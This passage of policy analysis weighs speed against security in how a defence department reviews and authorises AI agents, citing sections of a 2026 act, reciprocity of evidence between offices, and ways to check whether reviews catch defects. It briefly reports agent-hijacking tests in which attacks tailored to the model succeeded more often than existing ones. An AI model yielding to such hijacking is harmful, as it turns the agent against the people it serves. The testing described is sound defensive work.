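The department itself has criticised security reviews, saying in its announcement of the Construct that the older process slowed the delivery of secure systems and left them vulnerable to sophisticated adversaries. Congress has acted on similar concerns. Section 1521 of the 2026 act sets mandatory timelines for authorising officials who handle cloud services, and AFCEA reports that the act also requires a faster review process for software and hardware. Under section 1513, the department must weigh the benefits of new security rules against how much they would slow AI down.

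A slow review can also create risks. If staff wait a year for an approved agent, some will use an unapproved one that nobody has reviewed or is monitoring. Congress seems to share this concern, since the section 1512 report must cover the risks of unauthorised AI software.

Cutting reviews also has critics. An article in Lawfare warns that the assessment framework under section 1533 may focus less on safety than its text suggests, because the department prioritises speed.

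Neither side has much measured evidence. The department's announcement gives no figures for the delays reviews caused or the breaches they prevented. The best evidence about the value of reviews comes from tests. In CAISI's hijacking tests, attacks written for the model succeeded far more often than the best existing attack, a danger that more documents would not have revealed.

Offices can save time on documents more safely than on tests. Many agents share a platform, so one office can reuse another's evidence about the harness, the hosting and the model. This practice is called reciprocity. The second office then has to review only what differs, such as its data, tools and recipients. The evidence must match the version and settings in use, or the second office will rely on an approval for a different system.

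An office can test whether its reviews catch problems by putting five known defects into an invented package and counting how many the reviewers find. It can also record how often a review changes a design. If 20 reviews in a row change nothing, the reviewers may only be checking that the forms are complete.
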